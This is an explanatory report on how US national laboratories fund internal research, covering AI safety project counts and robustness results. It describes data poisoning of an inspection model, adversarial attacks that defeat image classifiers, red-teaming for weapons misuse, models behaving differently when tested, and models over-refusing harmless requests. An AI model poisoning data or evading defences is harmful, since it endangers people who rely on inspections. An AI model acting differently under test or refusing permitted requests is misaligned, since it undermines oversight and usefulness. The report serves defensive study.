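Under the 2015 order, the laboratory sent its chosen projects to the Department's local site office for concurrence, the federal sign-off on each project. Officials checked that each project was relevant to the Department's missions, followed its policy and did not duplicate other work. Berkeley Lab's *BSA FY21 LDRD Process Chart* (2020) allowed one month for this step, from 1 September, when the laboratory notified the winners and requested concurrence, to 1 October, when it expected to receive the sign-off and start work.

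The 2026 order removes the requirement. A site office now authorises the laboratory's LDRD programme as a whole, based on a plan that describes how the laboratory selects projects and which kinds of research it will fund. The laboratory must submit a new plan at least every five years, and whenever it significantly changes its selection process.

The change is probably part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reported in August that the Department had revised or cancelled about 58 directives in the first phase of that effort.

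Project-by-project concurrence may not have ended at every laboratory at once. A contractor can remain bound by a cancelled order until the Department changes its contract, as it did for Fermilab on 18 August. The NNSA may also set its own policies, and could keep requiring concurrence at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore.

Dropping concurrence saves time, but it means no one outside the laboratory has to look at every project. This may matter more at the science and energy laboratories. In 2017 the advisory committee found that the three national security laboratories already coordinated their LDRD work informally, and it urged the others to do the same.

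Reviews continue after a project begins. The committee found that laboratories checked spending at least every quarter and technical progress at least once in mid-year. A panel of specialists reviewed multi-year projects before releasing money for the second or third year, and a laboratory could end a failing project early. Livermore also asked applicants for an exit strategy, a plan for what should follow the project. When a project is complete, the laboratory must send a report on it to the Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, subject to classification.

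### Types and sizes of project

Livermore's 247 projects in fiscal 2025 cost an average of $715,150. Nine received less than $100,000, and 27 received more than $1 million. Twenty strategic initiatives, which bring several disciplines together on one mission problem, received 38 percent of the money. Another 51 percent went to 159 exploratory research projects, which address a specific research question or strengthen one of the laboratory's core skills.

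Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* (2026) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) give similar breakdowns. The average in the table is the money spent on each type divided by the number of projects. Livermore's averages are approximate because the lab publishes rounded shares.

| Laboratory | Type of project | Projects | Share of LDRD money | Average cost ($ thousand) |
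|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Livermore | Exploratory research | 159 | 51% | 570 |
| | Strategic initiatives | 20 | 38% | 3,360 |
| | Laboratory-wide competition | 43 | 8% | 330 |
| | Disruptive research | 8 | 2% | 440 |
| | Feasibility studies | 17 | 1% | 100 |
| Los Alamos | Directed research | 46 | 36% | 1,760 |
| | Exploratory research | 193 | 25% | 300 |
| | Director's initiatives | 19 | 22% | 2,580 |
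| | Mission foundations | 24 | 6% | 530 |
| | Postdoctoral research | 102 | 4% | 90 |
| | Research centres | 7 | 4% | 1,340 |
| | Early-career research | 51 | 4% | 160 |
| Oak Ridge | Director's R&D | 105 | 72% | 450 |
| | Seed projects | 52 | 11% | 140 |
| | University of Tennessee fellowships | 16 | 6% | 230 |
| | Distinguished staff fellowships | 16 | 5% | 220 |
| | Early-career competition | 22 | 4% | 110 |
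| | Strategic hires | 6 | 3% | 280 |

All three laboratories reserve a large share of their LDRD funds for research that managers request. At Los Alamos, directed research follows a yearly strategic plan, and a typical project gets about $2 million a year for three years. Exploratory research, the laboratory's main route for ideas that come purely from staff, has more than four times as many projects as directed research but less money.

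Los Alamos also has a quicker route for its leaders' priorities, called a director's initiative. A senior manager champions the project, the LDRD office invites a proposal, and technical reviewers assess it without ranking it against competitors. One such project tests AI systems for use across the laboratory's missions and assesses their risks in areas such as biosecurity. A senior manager who wants work on AI risk can therefore get it started without an open competition.

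Oak Ridge puts nearly three quarters of its LDRD money into the Director's R&D programme, which it mostly divides into themed initiatives. The AI initiative is for "secure, trustworthy, and energy-efficient AI", so a proposal on AI security clearly fits there. At Livermore, the same proposal would have to fall under computing or one of the mission areas. Committees reviewed proposals to Oak Ridge's Director's R&D programme in two rounds around 2007 before the leadership team approved the final list, according to the lab's *ORNL LDRD Director's R&D Fund Overview*.

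Sandia National Laboratories divides its programme into investment areas, each with its own research priorities. Its *Laboratory Directed Research & Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes seven areas based on scientific disciplines and others that match the laboratory's five national security portfolios. Separate strategic initiatives include Grand Challenges, in which large teams tackle a major research obstacle, and Mission Campaigns, which are sets of related projects meant to bring an idea to practical use. One campaign studies how to gain confidence in digital systems whose failure would have severe consequences. Sandia also names trusted AI tools as a distinctive aim of its AI research. The programme's median project cost $445,000.

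A yearly competition is slow for a field that changes as fast as AI. In Berkeley's 2017 timetable, the call for proposals went out in December, submissions were due in March, and work began the following October. Smaller projects can start sooner. Livermore can launch a one-year feasibility study mid-year, Sandia has a scheme called Exploratory Express for short projects, and Los Alamos introduced rolling calls late in fiscal 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL LDRD Seed Money Fund Overview*, an older page, describes a committee that met monthly to consider proposals submitted at any time.

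Most of the money in a given year may already be committed to projects from earlier years. About a third of the projects that Los Alamos counted in fiscal 2025 were new (149 of 442), as were nearly half of Sandia's (260 of 536). A laboratory that decided to make AI safety a priority would still need two or three years to shift much of its portfolio, unless it ended existing projects early.

### How many proposals succeed?

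Few acceptance rates are public, and Berkeley Lab has published the most useful ones. It funded 94 of 231 proposals in 2013 (41 percent) and 88 of 166 in 2017 (53 percent), according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee. The lab's *LDRD Program Announces FY26 Projects* (2025) lists 170 submissions and 113 funded projects for fiscal 2026, which would be an acceptance rate of 66 percent.

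These figures probably overstate a new applicant's chances. Berkeley's projects for 2026 include some that began in 2024 and 2025, and it should be easier to get another year of funding for a project that is going well than a first year for a new idea.

The odds may be much lower in a competition for joint projects between laboratories. For fiscal 2025 the Department named four subjects for such projects, one of them "Fundamental AI". The Nevada National Security Site submitted nine ideas in two of the other subjects, and reviewers invited full proposals for five. The site's *SDRD achieves astronomical 56% Invited Full Proposals from DOE Interlaboratory Call* treats that as a remarkable success, although it was only the first round.

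### Who can receive the money?

Laboratory staff lead the projects. Postdoctoral researchers can sometimes apply too, although for fiscal 2021 Berkeley Lab required those who won early-career funding to move into a scientific staff job before the project began. Los Alamos limited its early-career projects to people who had earned their highest degree in the previous ten years and joined the technical staff in the previous three.

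A laboratory can use LDRD money to pay outside collaborators. In fiscal 2025, 75 of Livermore's projects, or 30 percent, had at least one collaborator paid this way. These collaborators came from 73 institutions. The share of projects with paid collaborators has stayed between 30 and 33 percent since fiscal 2021. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that most of its LDRD collaborations involve no payment.

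A university group or non-profit working on AI safety needs a laboratory scientist who will lead the project and include the group in its budget. Unlike an open grant programme, LDRD offers no obvious way in for an outside group with a good idea but no contacts at a laboratory.

### A hypothetical proposal on corrupted training data

The following case is invented, and its likely fate is reasoning from the rules and criteria above.

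Suppose a computer scientist at Livermore wants to protect a model that inspects X-ray images of welds. The scientist proposes a method for finding images of cracked welds that an attacker has labelled as sound, before the model is trained on them. Three years of work would cost $1.7 million at the average for an exploratory project, which is about $570,000 a year.

Mission relevance helps the proposal from the start. Bad welds matter in weapons and reactors, so the scientist can explain to the contact for nuclear deterrence or computing why the laboratory needs the method. The link to weapons would also help if the recent limit on the NNSA's AI research applies to LDRD.

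But if a weapons programme already pays Livermore to check this particular set of images, LDRD may not add to that budget, so the scientist should propose a general method and use the welds as a test case. The project must also be able to reach its goals without money from the weapons programme.

Novelty is harder to show. Researchers at universities and companies also study corrupted training data, and a reviewer will ask what Livermore can add. A good answer is that the laboratory has small, sensitive sets of images that outsiders cannot use. To corrupt 1 percent of the data, an attacker has to plant 1,000 images in a set of 100,000 but only ten in a set of 1,000, and ten may be much harder to detect statistically. If the reviewers doubt that any method could find them, the scientist could first ask for a one-year feasibility study costing roughly $100,000.

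The result also depends on who reads the proposal. Welding experts would understand the value of the method and could tell whether the images were realistic, but they might not notice that the scientist planned to test the method only against a careless attacker. A specialist in AI security would want a test in which the attacker knows how the detector works and tries to evade it. Mid-sized projects often have no outside reviewers, so a panel without such a specialist could approve a weak test, or reject a strong proposal because it looked like routine data cleaning.

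If the panel ranks the proposal highly, Livermore's leaders still have to choose it over projects on lasers, materials and biology. In fiscal 2025 the NNSA would then have checked whether the proposal was relevant and whether it duplicated other work. Similar work at Sandia could have been a problem unless the scientist had explained the difference or made Sandia a partner.

After a year, the scientist would need results to justify more money. Reviewers might ask how many planted images the method found and how many good images it wrongly flagged. A method that found nine of the ten planted images but also flagged 300 good ones would give inspectors a lot to check, though it might still be worth funding for another year.

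### How would general AI alignment fare?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose another scientist proposes an alignment project to study whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The research could matter for almost any use of AI, but the LDRD rules require the scientist to show a link to the Department's missions, so this breadth is a weakness.

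The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's 2017 weights show how much the link could matter. The scores below, out of 10, are invented. The last column is for the same alignment research applied to AI agents that run fusion experiments. LDRD researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are already deploying such agents on two of the lab's supercomputers.

| Criterion | Weight | Corrupted training data | General alignment | Alignment of fusion agents |
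|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance and impact | 35% | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Uniqueness | 30% | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Quality | 20% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Team | 15% | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted score | | 7.4 | 5.5 | 7.2 |

The general proposal scores lower even though it is more original, and a perfect score for uniqueness would raise it only to about 6.1. Applying the research to fusion agents nearly closes the gap without changing the quality of the science or the team. A reviewer who thought misaligned AI was itself a national security threat would score the general version much higher, so the scores depend a good deal on how the panel understands the mission.

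The low team score is also a guess, but a laboratory that has done little alignment research will have few people to lead or judge a project. An outside partner could help with expertise. It would be harder to meet the criterion that a project should have a realistic chance of becoming a large Department programme, since the scientist would have to name an office that might one day pay for alignment research.

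The scientist might do better in a competition for unusual ideas. Livermore's disruptive research projects are supposed to overturn accepted ways of thinking or open new directions, and its laboratory-wide competition favours basic research. Together, the two received about a tenth of the laboratory's LDRD money in fiscal 2025.

If the work is tied to fusion agents, the scientist would spend time on the details of one application and might learn less about models in general. But the research could also be better, because the scientist would have a real system with real operators to study. The project might appear in a public list under fusion or computing, with no mention of alignment in its title. The laboratories' annual reports describe funded projects, so a shortage of alignment projects in them could mean that reviewers reject such proposals or that hardly anyone submits them.

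## How much AI trustworthiness and security work has the money paid for?

There is no official figure. Public project summaries in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's fiscal 2025 report and Argonne National Laboratory's *2025 LDRD Annual Report* (2026) suggest that the share is small, at least at those two laboratories. Of the 228 projects they finished that year, four were mainly about the reliability, security, explainability or misuse of AI, and seven more were borderline. Together they probably cost between $0.9 million and $2.4 million in fiscal 2025.

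### Why there is no official figure

The Department of Energy's annual report to Congress gives no figure for AI. The report is meant to show how far LDRD supports the national security mission, which doesn't require sorting projects by subject. The department provides its list of the year's projects separately, as an appendix.

Even a complete list of titles would be a poor guide to how much of this work was funded. Oak Ridge's "Credible, Trustworthy, Automated Materials Discovery Beyond Inorganics" used AI to predict the structure of materials. Argonne's "AI Infrastructure and Grid Security Platform" was a tool for choosing where to build data centres. A keyword search would probably find both, but neither project studied whether an AI system was trustworthy or secure. The same search could easily miss Argonne's "Geospatial Post-Processing of Large Language Model-Extracted Events", which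 tested how far nuclear safeguards analysts could rely on a language model.

The laboratories also label AI work differently. Oak Ridge groups its larger projects by initiative, and six of those it finished in fiscal 2025 belonged to its AI initiative. Eleven of its finished projects have titles that mention AI, machine learning or a type of AI model, but only four of them came from that initiative. Argonne lists its projects by number, without subject headings.

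Some results are not public. Oak Ridge lists a project called "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale" and names its five researchers, but withholds the results as Controlled Unclassified Information, which is unclassified government information that only some people may see. Argonne's entire published summary of a project on lithium compounds is "Project final report is complete."

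### How many projects involve AI?

Sandia reported that about 80 of its LDRD projects, roughly 20 percent, had a significant AI focus in fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2021, it reported 126 projects, or 28 percent, that focused on AI or made significant use of it. The 2021 definition is broader because it includes work such as a materials project that relies heavily on machine learning, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in wording. Neither count shows how many projects studied AI safety.

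Project titles give a rough idea of how common AI was in projects at the other two laboratories in fiscal 2025. AI, machine learning or a type of AI model appears in the titles of 45 of Argonne's 133 finished projects (34 percent) and 11 of Oak Ridge's 95 (12 percent). Both figures understate the use of AI because some projects used it without naming it in their titles. One Argonne team tested how well power electronics withstand radiation and trained a model to predict the results, but only the electronics appear in the project's title.

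AI seems to be taking up more of Argonne's programme. Its project numbers begin with the fiscal year in which the work started. Among finished projects, 36 of the 86 that started in fiscal 2025 (42 percent) have AI in the title, compared with nine of the 47 that started earlier (19 percent). This comparison could overstate the increase, because the 2025 projects all ended within a year, and a few months may be enough to try out a language model but not to build an X-ray instrument.

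Fifteen of Argonne's AI projects have consecutive numbers, which suggests the laboratory chose them together in a special round for AI. They include work on power outages, galaxy clusters, viruses in wastewater and the design of particle accelerators. Only one of the 15 was mainly about AI safety.

### What the count includes

A project counts as AI safety work here if it mainly studied the reliability, security, explainability or misuse of AI. It is borderline if one of these topics was a substantial part of the work but the project had another main aim, or if the main aim is unclear from the summary.

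The words "main question" matter because researchers who build an AI model nearly always test it. One Argonne team trained a model to identify crystal structures from X-ray patterns and reported that it got the crystal system right 77 percent of the time. That figure measures reliability, but the team's aim was to identify crystals. If every project that reported an accuracy figure counted, nearly all applied AI research would count as AI safety research.

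The rule also excludes security research that uses AI to defend other systems rather than securing the AI itself. Three projects in Oak Ridge's AI initiative were excluded for this reason. One trained AI agents to place decoys on a network, so that an intruder would attack a fake server instead of the real one. Another developed software to detect attacks on vehicles and other connected systems, and the third put small machine-learning models on household and industrial devices to spot intrusions. The decoy project would have counted if its main question had been whether an intruder could fool the AI agent.

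### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge finished 95 projects in fiscal 2025, out of 217 that were active during the year. Two meet the rule.

The vulnerability project is one of them. Oak Ridge has published only the project's title and staff, but a study of weaknesses in AI models is clearly AI security work.

The other, from the laboratory's seed programme for early ideas, dealt with how people and AI systems make decisions together. Its researchers wanted to address experts' hesitation to use AI they cannot understand, particularly in national security and critical infrastructure. They built visual tools around causal models, which represent what causes what, so that users can ask what a costly action would do before taking it. Explainability was one of several concerns behind the project, so a strict reader might call it borderline. It is included because the work as a whole was about helping people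 understand and steer an AI system.

Two projects are borderline:

- "Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications" developed methods for explaining a model's predictions and measuring their uncertainty. On its title alone it would clearly count. But most of the results that Oak Ridge describes are forecasts of river flow, floods and weather, along with a large weather model trained on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer.
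- A seed project worked on privacy in federated learning, a method by which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. The researchers added random noise during training to make it harder to recover private information. This protects the data more than the model, though an attacker who extracts private records from a model is exploiting a weakness in an AI system.

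Oak Ridge's AI initiative is meant for secure and trustworthy AI, but only one of the six projects it finished in fiscal 2025 clearly studied AI security or trustworthiness. Another was borderline, and the other four used AI for cyber defence or materials research. An initiative's stated purpose is therefore weak evidence of what its projects study, and adding up the budgets of initiatives with "trustworthy" in their descriptions would greatly overstate the amount of AI safety work.

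The count relies on titles for most of Oak Ridge's projects outside the AI initiative, so it could have missed a project like Argonne's study of language models for safeguards, whose title gives little hint of its main question.

### Argonne

Argonne's report covers 133 finished projects, out of 191 active in fiscal 2025. (Its introduction gives fiscal 2024 as the year they finished, but this must be a mistake, because 86 of them started in 2025.) The count uses the full summary of every project, and again two meet the rule.

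SAFER-AI is the clearest example at either laboratory. Its researchers developed a red-teaming method, in which testers act as attackers or malicious users to find out what harm an AI model could do. They were concerned with threats to critical infrastructure and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They tested the method on harmless stand-ins for sensitive technologies, which may be why Argonne could describe the project publicly.

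The safeguards study examined how well language models identify places mentioned in public documents. A model can put an event in the wrong town or country because place names are often ambiguous and some documents contain false information. The team tested ways of checking the model's answers against authoritative maps. The study is less obviously AI safety work than SAFER-AI, but its main question was whether people could rely on a model's output where a mistake would matter.

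Five Argonne projects are borderline. One aimed to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, and to make the model's sources clearer to people who work with power-system data. It is borderline because those aims sound like trustworthiness research, but most of the work went into a better way of searching the data.

The other four measured how well AI did a particular job. In a project called Nepho, researchers wrote 144 multiple-choice questions to test whether models could interpret weather charts. Other teams tested programs that predict the shapes of proteins, AI agents that design materials for water treatment, and language-model agents that collect information from websites. Accuracy is part of trustworthiness, so these tests could count as trustworthiness work. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether a tool was useful for their own work, and they might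 have accepted one with failures that would matter in other uses.

In one excluded project, an Argonne team used activation steering to find flaws in X-ray images. This technique changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal calculations while it runs. AI safety researchers also use it, for example to make a model more truthful. The laboratory now has people who know the method, but the project did not study AI safety.

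### The combined count

| | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Projects active in fiscal 2025 | 217 | 191 | 408 |
| Projects finished and reviewed | 95 | 133 | 228 |
| AI, machine learning or a type of AI model in the title | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Included as AI safety work | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Borderline | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Low share (included only) | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| High share (with borderline) | 4.2% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

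Argonne had four times as many projects with AI in the title as Oak Ridge but the same number that clearly studied AI safety. With totals this small, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to use a count of AI projects, such as Sandia's, to estimate the amount of safety work.

The low count of four depends on individual decisions about which projects to include. Leaving out the Oak Ridge project on human and AI decisions and the Argonne safeguards study would cut it to two, leaving only the vulnerability project and SAFER-AI, which both deal with attack or misuse. The Oak Ridge and Argonne projects deal with when and how people should rely on AI, which is harder to separate from ordinary work on making a tool useful.

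### What the projects cost

Neither laboratory publishes the cost of individual projects, so any estimate has to use averages. For Oak Ridge, the estimate uses separate averages for the Director's R&D programme and the seed programme, each of which funded one included project and one borderline project. For Argonne, only the overall average is available.

The low estimate counts only the included projects, and the high estimate adds the borderline ones.

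| Type of project | Average cost ($ thousand) | Projects, low | Projects, high | Low estimate ($ thousand) | High estimate ($ thousand) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oak Ridge, Director's R&D | 449 | 1 | 2 | 449 | 897 |
| Oak Ridge, seed | 135 | 1 | 2 | 135 | 271 |
| Argonne, all types | 179 | 2 | 7 | 358 | 1,254 |
| Total | | 4 | 11 | 942 | 2,422 |

By the same method, all 228 finished projects cost about $53 million in fiscal 2025. AI safety work therefore made up between 1.8 and 4.5 percent of that total, close to its share of the projects.

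The Argonne figures are probably too high. All seven of its projects started and finished in fiscal 2025, and Argonne has a separate scheme, Swift, for projects of up to a year. Another project from the apparent AI round, on fundamental physics, took three to four months, and SAFER-AI may have been just as short. If Argonne's seven projects cost half the laboratory's average, the combined range would fall to about $0.8 million to $1.8 million.

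The Oak Ridge estimate covers only one year of work that may have lasted longer. A Director's R&D project that ran for three years at the average rate would have cost about $1.3 million. The vulnerability project may also have had a larger budget than average, since "at scale" suggests heavy use of computing.

The estimate depends as much on the rule for which projects count as on the choice of average. If AI used for cyber defence counted as AI safety work, Oak Ridge's three projects of that kind would add about $1.3 million, more than the low estimate for both laboratories combined. This is one reason to be wary of a total for "AI security" if it is unclear whether the projects used AI for defence or protected AI systems.

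### What the public record leaves out

The two reports describe only finished projects. At the end of the year, another 122 were still running at Oak Ridge and 58 at Argonne. If AI safety work made up the same share of these 180 projects as of the finished ones, they would include three to nine more AI safety projects. The two laboratories would then have seven to 20 in total, costing roughly $1.8 million to $4.5 million in fiscal 2025.

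The share among unfinished projects could well be different. Lists of finished projects lag behind a laboratory's current interests, because a three-year project that ended in September 2025 began in 2022, before most laboratories had much experience with large language models. If interest in AI safety has grown since then, newer projects would include more of it. Nearly two thirds of Argonne's finished projects started in 2025, so its list lags less but leans heavily towards short projects. It would not include a large AI safety project that began in 2024 or 2025 and was planned to run for three years.

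Restrictions on publication probably also make the count too low, and they affect AI security more than most subjects. A description of how to break an AI model can help an attacker, and models the government uses are especially sensitive targets. A project on explaining river forecasts doesn't carry that risk, so the public record likely overrepresents trustworthiness research relative to security research. Oak Ridge's vulnerability project can be counted because the laboratory lists it, but a laboratory may leave a classified project out of its public report or give it a title that doesn't reveal its connection to AI.

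### Can the count be extended to all 17 laboratories?

If AI safety work made up the same share of LDRD at every laboratory as it did of the finished projects at Oak Ridge and Argonne, there would have been 46 to 128 such projects in fiscal 2025, costing about $18 million to $46 million.

That assumption is weak because Oak Ridge and Argonne together account for about a tenth of LDRD spending, and neither is a weapons laboratory. The three weapons laboratories, which spend most of the money, do more classified work and have particular reasons to worry about AI systems that fail or come under attack. The share of AI trustworthiness and security work there may well be higher, but someone would have to read their public lists project by project, in the same way, to find out.

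A single large project could also change the total substantially. The Los Alamos director's initiative on AI testing and risk would probably meet the rule. The laboratory has not published its cost, but at the average for such initiatives, about $2.6 million, it would have cost more than the high estimate for all 11 projects at Oak Ridge and Argonne combined.

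## What have funded projects found about making AI models robust and secure?

LDRD researchers at Livermore and Los Alamos have made image classifiers harder to fool, but an attacker who knows how a defence works can still often beat it. In a standard test on small photographs, Livermore's best model mislabelled about a quarter of the manipulated images, and the researchers estimated that matching human accuracy would take an impractical amount of computing. The laboratories have published much less on corrupted training data, language models, and whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

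LDRD paid for all the laboratory projects described below except two Livermore papers on language models, which are included as background.

### Livermore's tests of language models

A language model can answer most questions correctly and still reveal private information or help someone build a bomb. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory co-wrote two papers for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning that measured such failures separately. In an article on the papers, the lab credits LDRD with funding AI safety projects in general but does not name it as a funder of these two.

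For *TrustLLM* (2024), a team led by Lehigh University tested 16 models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on 30 public datasets. The team defined eight dimensions of trustworthiness, including truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. No model did well on all of them. The best model at recognising stereotypes was right only 65 percent of the time. Some models had inflated safety scores because they refused harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, which made them less useful.

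The other paper dealt with compression, which makes a model smaller so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues applied five compression techniques to leading models. Some were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and others were forms of pruning, which removes the less important numbers. Quantised models generally kept higher trust scores than pruned ones. On some tasks, models stored at 4 bits per number did better than those at 3 or 8 bits. But the same compression could raise a model's ethics and fairness scores while lowering its privacy score, so anyone who compresses a model needs to test each property again.

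Researchers elsewhere have since found a similar pattern with other kinds of compression. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) examines methods that shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These methods usually worsened at least one aspect of trustworthiness, which varied by model and method. One method kept an 8-billion-parameter model close to its original scores on all three aspects measured, so the damage is avoidable. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) examines the related trade-off between more efficient training and vulnerability.

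### How robust can an image classifier become?

Another Livermore paper at the same conference does name an LDRD project, 23-ERD-030, in its acknowledgements. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) studied CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The best classifiers label almost all of these photographs correctly. But when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range (about 3 percent), the best published accuracy was 71 percent.

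The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developers attack their own model while training it:

1. They add a small random change to a training image.
2. They calculate which way to move each colour value to increase the model's error, and move it slightly in that direction. They trim any change that exceeds the limit.
3. They repeat the second step, usually ten times.
4. They train the model to give the altered image its original label.

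This makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as ordinary training. The Livermore team wanted to know whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of model, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million computer-generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results, which for perfect image quality is:

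L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the model's loss, a measure of its error that includes its performance on attacked images. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the team estimated the other values from its experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow. E stays the same, so it represents the error that scaling cannot remove.

The formula showed that the previous record-holding model was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same training budget, the team trained a model less than a third of the size on more data and beat the record by about one percentage point. A larger training run reached 73.71 percent.

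The formula also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. This figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computation than the team's best model needed. Still, it suggests that developers need better training methods, not just larger budgets.

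#### Why accuracy levels off, worked through

The best model labelled 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, then labelled the 2,629 images it got wrong. In many of them, the attack had changed what the picture showed, so an image of a horse might now look like another animal, or like nothing in particular.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original answer, or if a human labeller gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 10,000 images were invalid. The model classified 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 correctly, so its accuracy becomes 79.49 percent when the invalid images are removed.

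To estimate human accuracy, the team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model did. On average, the three people correctly labelled about 1,675 of the other 2,629, for an estimated total of 9,046 out of 10,000.

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of images | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Model's accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |
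| Gap (percentage points) | 16.75 | 16.97 |

The estimated human score on all images is close to the level at which the formula predicts models will stop improving. This supports the team's explanation that many of the remaining errors come from images whose labels no longer fit. But removing the invalid images raises the scores of both the model and people by about six points, so the gap between them does not narrow.

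The model's score was also bound to rise because the team looked for invalid images only among its errors. Some of the 7,371 images the model labelled correctly could be invalid too. The human figure is an upper estimate from three people who all worked on the project, and the attack targeted the model rather than them.

Excluding invalid images makes sense when comparing a model with a person, but it can be misleading when testing security. If an attacker alters an X-ray of a cracked weld so thoroughly that even an inspector sees a sound one, the attack has succeeded, because the cracked weld goes into service.

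### Cleaning images before classification

At Los Alamos, an LDRD team left the classifier alone and tried to remove the attack from the image first. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, used a diffusion model, a type of AI model that learns to remove random noise from images step by step. Their method works as follows:

1. For strong attacks, it first compresses the image to its main patterns, using a technique called Tucker decomposition. This discards fine irregularities, which may include part of the attack.
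2. It adds a little random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise and, if all goes well, the attacker's changes with it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, typically 10 to 40 times, and passes the image to the classifier.

The added noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without destroying the picture. The team's main idea was that many light cleanings damage an image less than one heavy cleaning with the same total number of steps.

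In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, the team used 24 loops of 20 steps, or 480 steps in all. If the image's values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the team's theory gives an expected squared error of 1 − ᾱ from one cleaning. Here ᾱ (alpha-bar) is the share of the original signal's variance left after adding the noise.

Under the standard noise schedule for these models, ᾱ is about 0.994 after 20 steps, so each light cleaning causes an error of about 0.0058. Repeating it 24 times causes an error of at most 24 × 0.0058 ≈ 0.14, a loss of 14 percent of the picture's variation. In a single heavy cleaning of 480 steps, ᾱ falls to about 0.10, and the picture would lose roughly 90 percent of its variation.

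Real images do not follow a bell curve, and the diffusion model adds some error in every loop. More importantly, the calculation covers only the damage to the picture. The team's formula for the total error still includes the attacker's change at its full size, so the theory does not prove that the loops remove it, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

#### How much the attacker knows

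The team tested LoRID against attackers who knew only the classifier and against attackers who also knew about the cleaning. The table shows LoRID's results on CIFAR-10 with the same 8/255 limit and the same classifier design. The comparison with adversarial training uses other researchers' published results.

| Defence | Does the attacker know the whole defence? | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
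|---|---|---:|---:|
| LoRID | No | 90.41% | 88.39% |
| LoRID | Yes | 84.20% | 59.14% |
| Best earlier cleaning method | Yes | 89.02% | 46.88% |
| Best adversarial training | Yes | 87.50% | 65.24% |

(A summary table in the paper gives 54.14 percent for LoRID against the informed attacker, but the main table and the text agree on 59.14.)

Zollicoffer and colleagues report a 23-point improvement, from 65.24 to 88.39 percent. The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because an attacker who knows the classifier knows all of that defence but only part of LoRID. When both attackers have full knowledge, LoRID does about six points worse than adversarial training. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks* (2025), which names LDRD as the funder, claims that LoRID beat other methods in every test. That is true of the other cleaning methods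 in this table, but not of adversarial training.

LoRID does very well against attackers who don't know about the cleaning, and such attackers are a realistic threat. But a laboratory that relied on the higher figure would be counting on attackers not knowing that it uses LoRID. The team has published its method, and an attacker could guess that the laboratory uses it.

The tests with informed attackers used only 512 images because each attack takes so much computing. That leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points.

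LoRID did better on ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photographs. It classified 56.54 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 44.39 percent for the best earlier cleaning method and 39.25 percent for the best adversarial training in the comparison. The limit was smaller, at 4/255. An exact attack on images this large would need too much memory, so the team used an approximation. A more exact attack might lower the score.

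The compression step helps only against strong attacks. When the attacker could change colour values by up to 32/255 but did not know about the cleaning, compression raised accuracy from 69.87 to 78.04 percent. At the usual limit of 8/255, it made almost no difference.

#### Tests and guarantees

All these scores depend on the attacks the researchers tried, and someone may invent a better one. Randomised smoothing, a method developed outside LDRD, avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A slight change to the image barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot change an answer that wins by a wide margin.

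On ImageNet, they could guarantee correct answers for 49 percent of images, provided that the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values) was below 0.5. LoRID's ImageNet test allowed each colour value to change by up to 4/255. For an image of the usual size, with about 150,000 colour values, that gives a total of up to about 6.1, or twelve times the guaranteed limit. A laboratory therefore has to choose between firm protection against very small changes and less certain protection against larger ones.

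### Corrupted training data

Minh Vu, one of LoRID's developers, told Los Alamos that the method could also clean training data for large models. The published experiments did not test this, because they cleaned images only after the classifiers had been trained.

Cleaning the training images with a diffusion model might help if an attacker had hidden a faint pattern in them, but it would not fix false labels. An attacker can label an ordinary photograph of a cracked weld as "sound" without altering the image, which leaves the model nothing to remove. A defence against false labels has to compare each label with the picture or with the labels of similar pictures.

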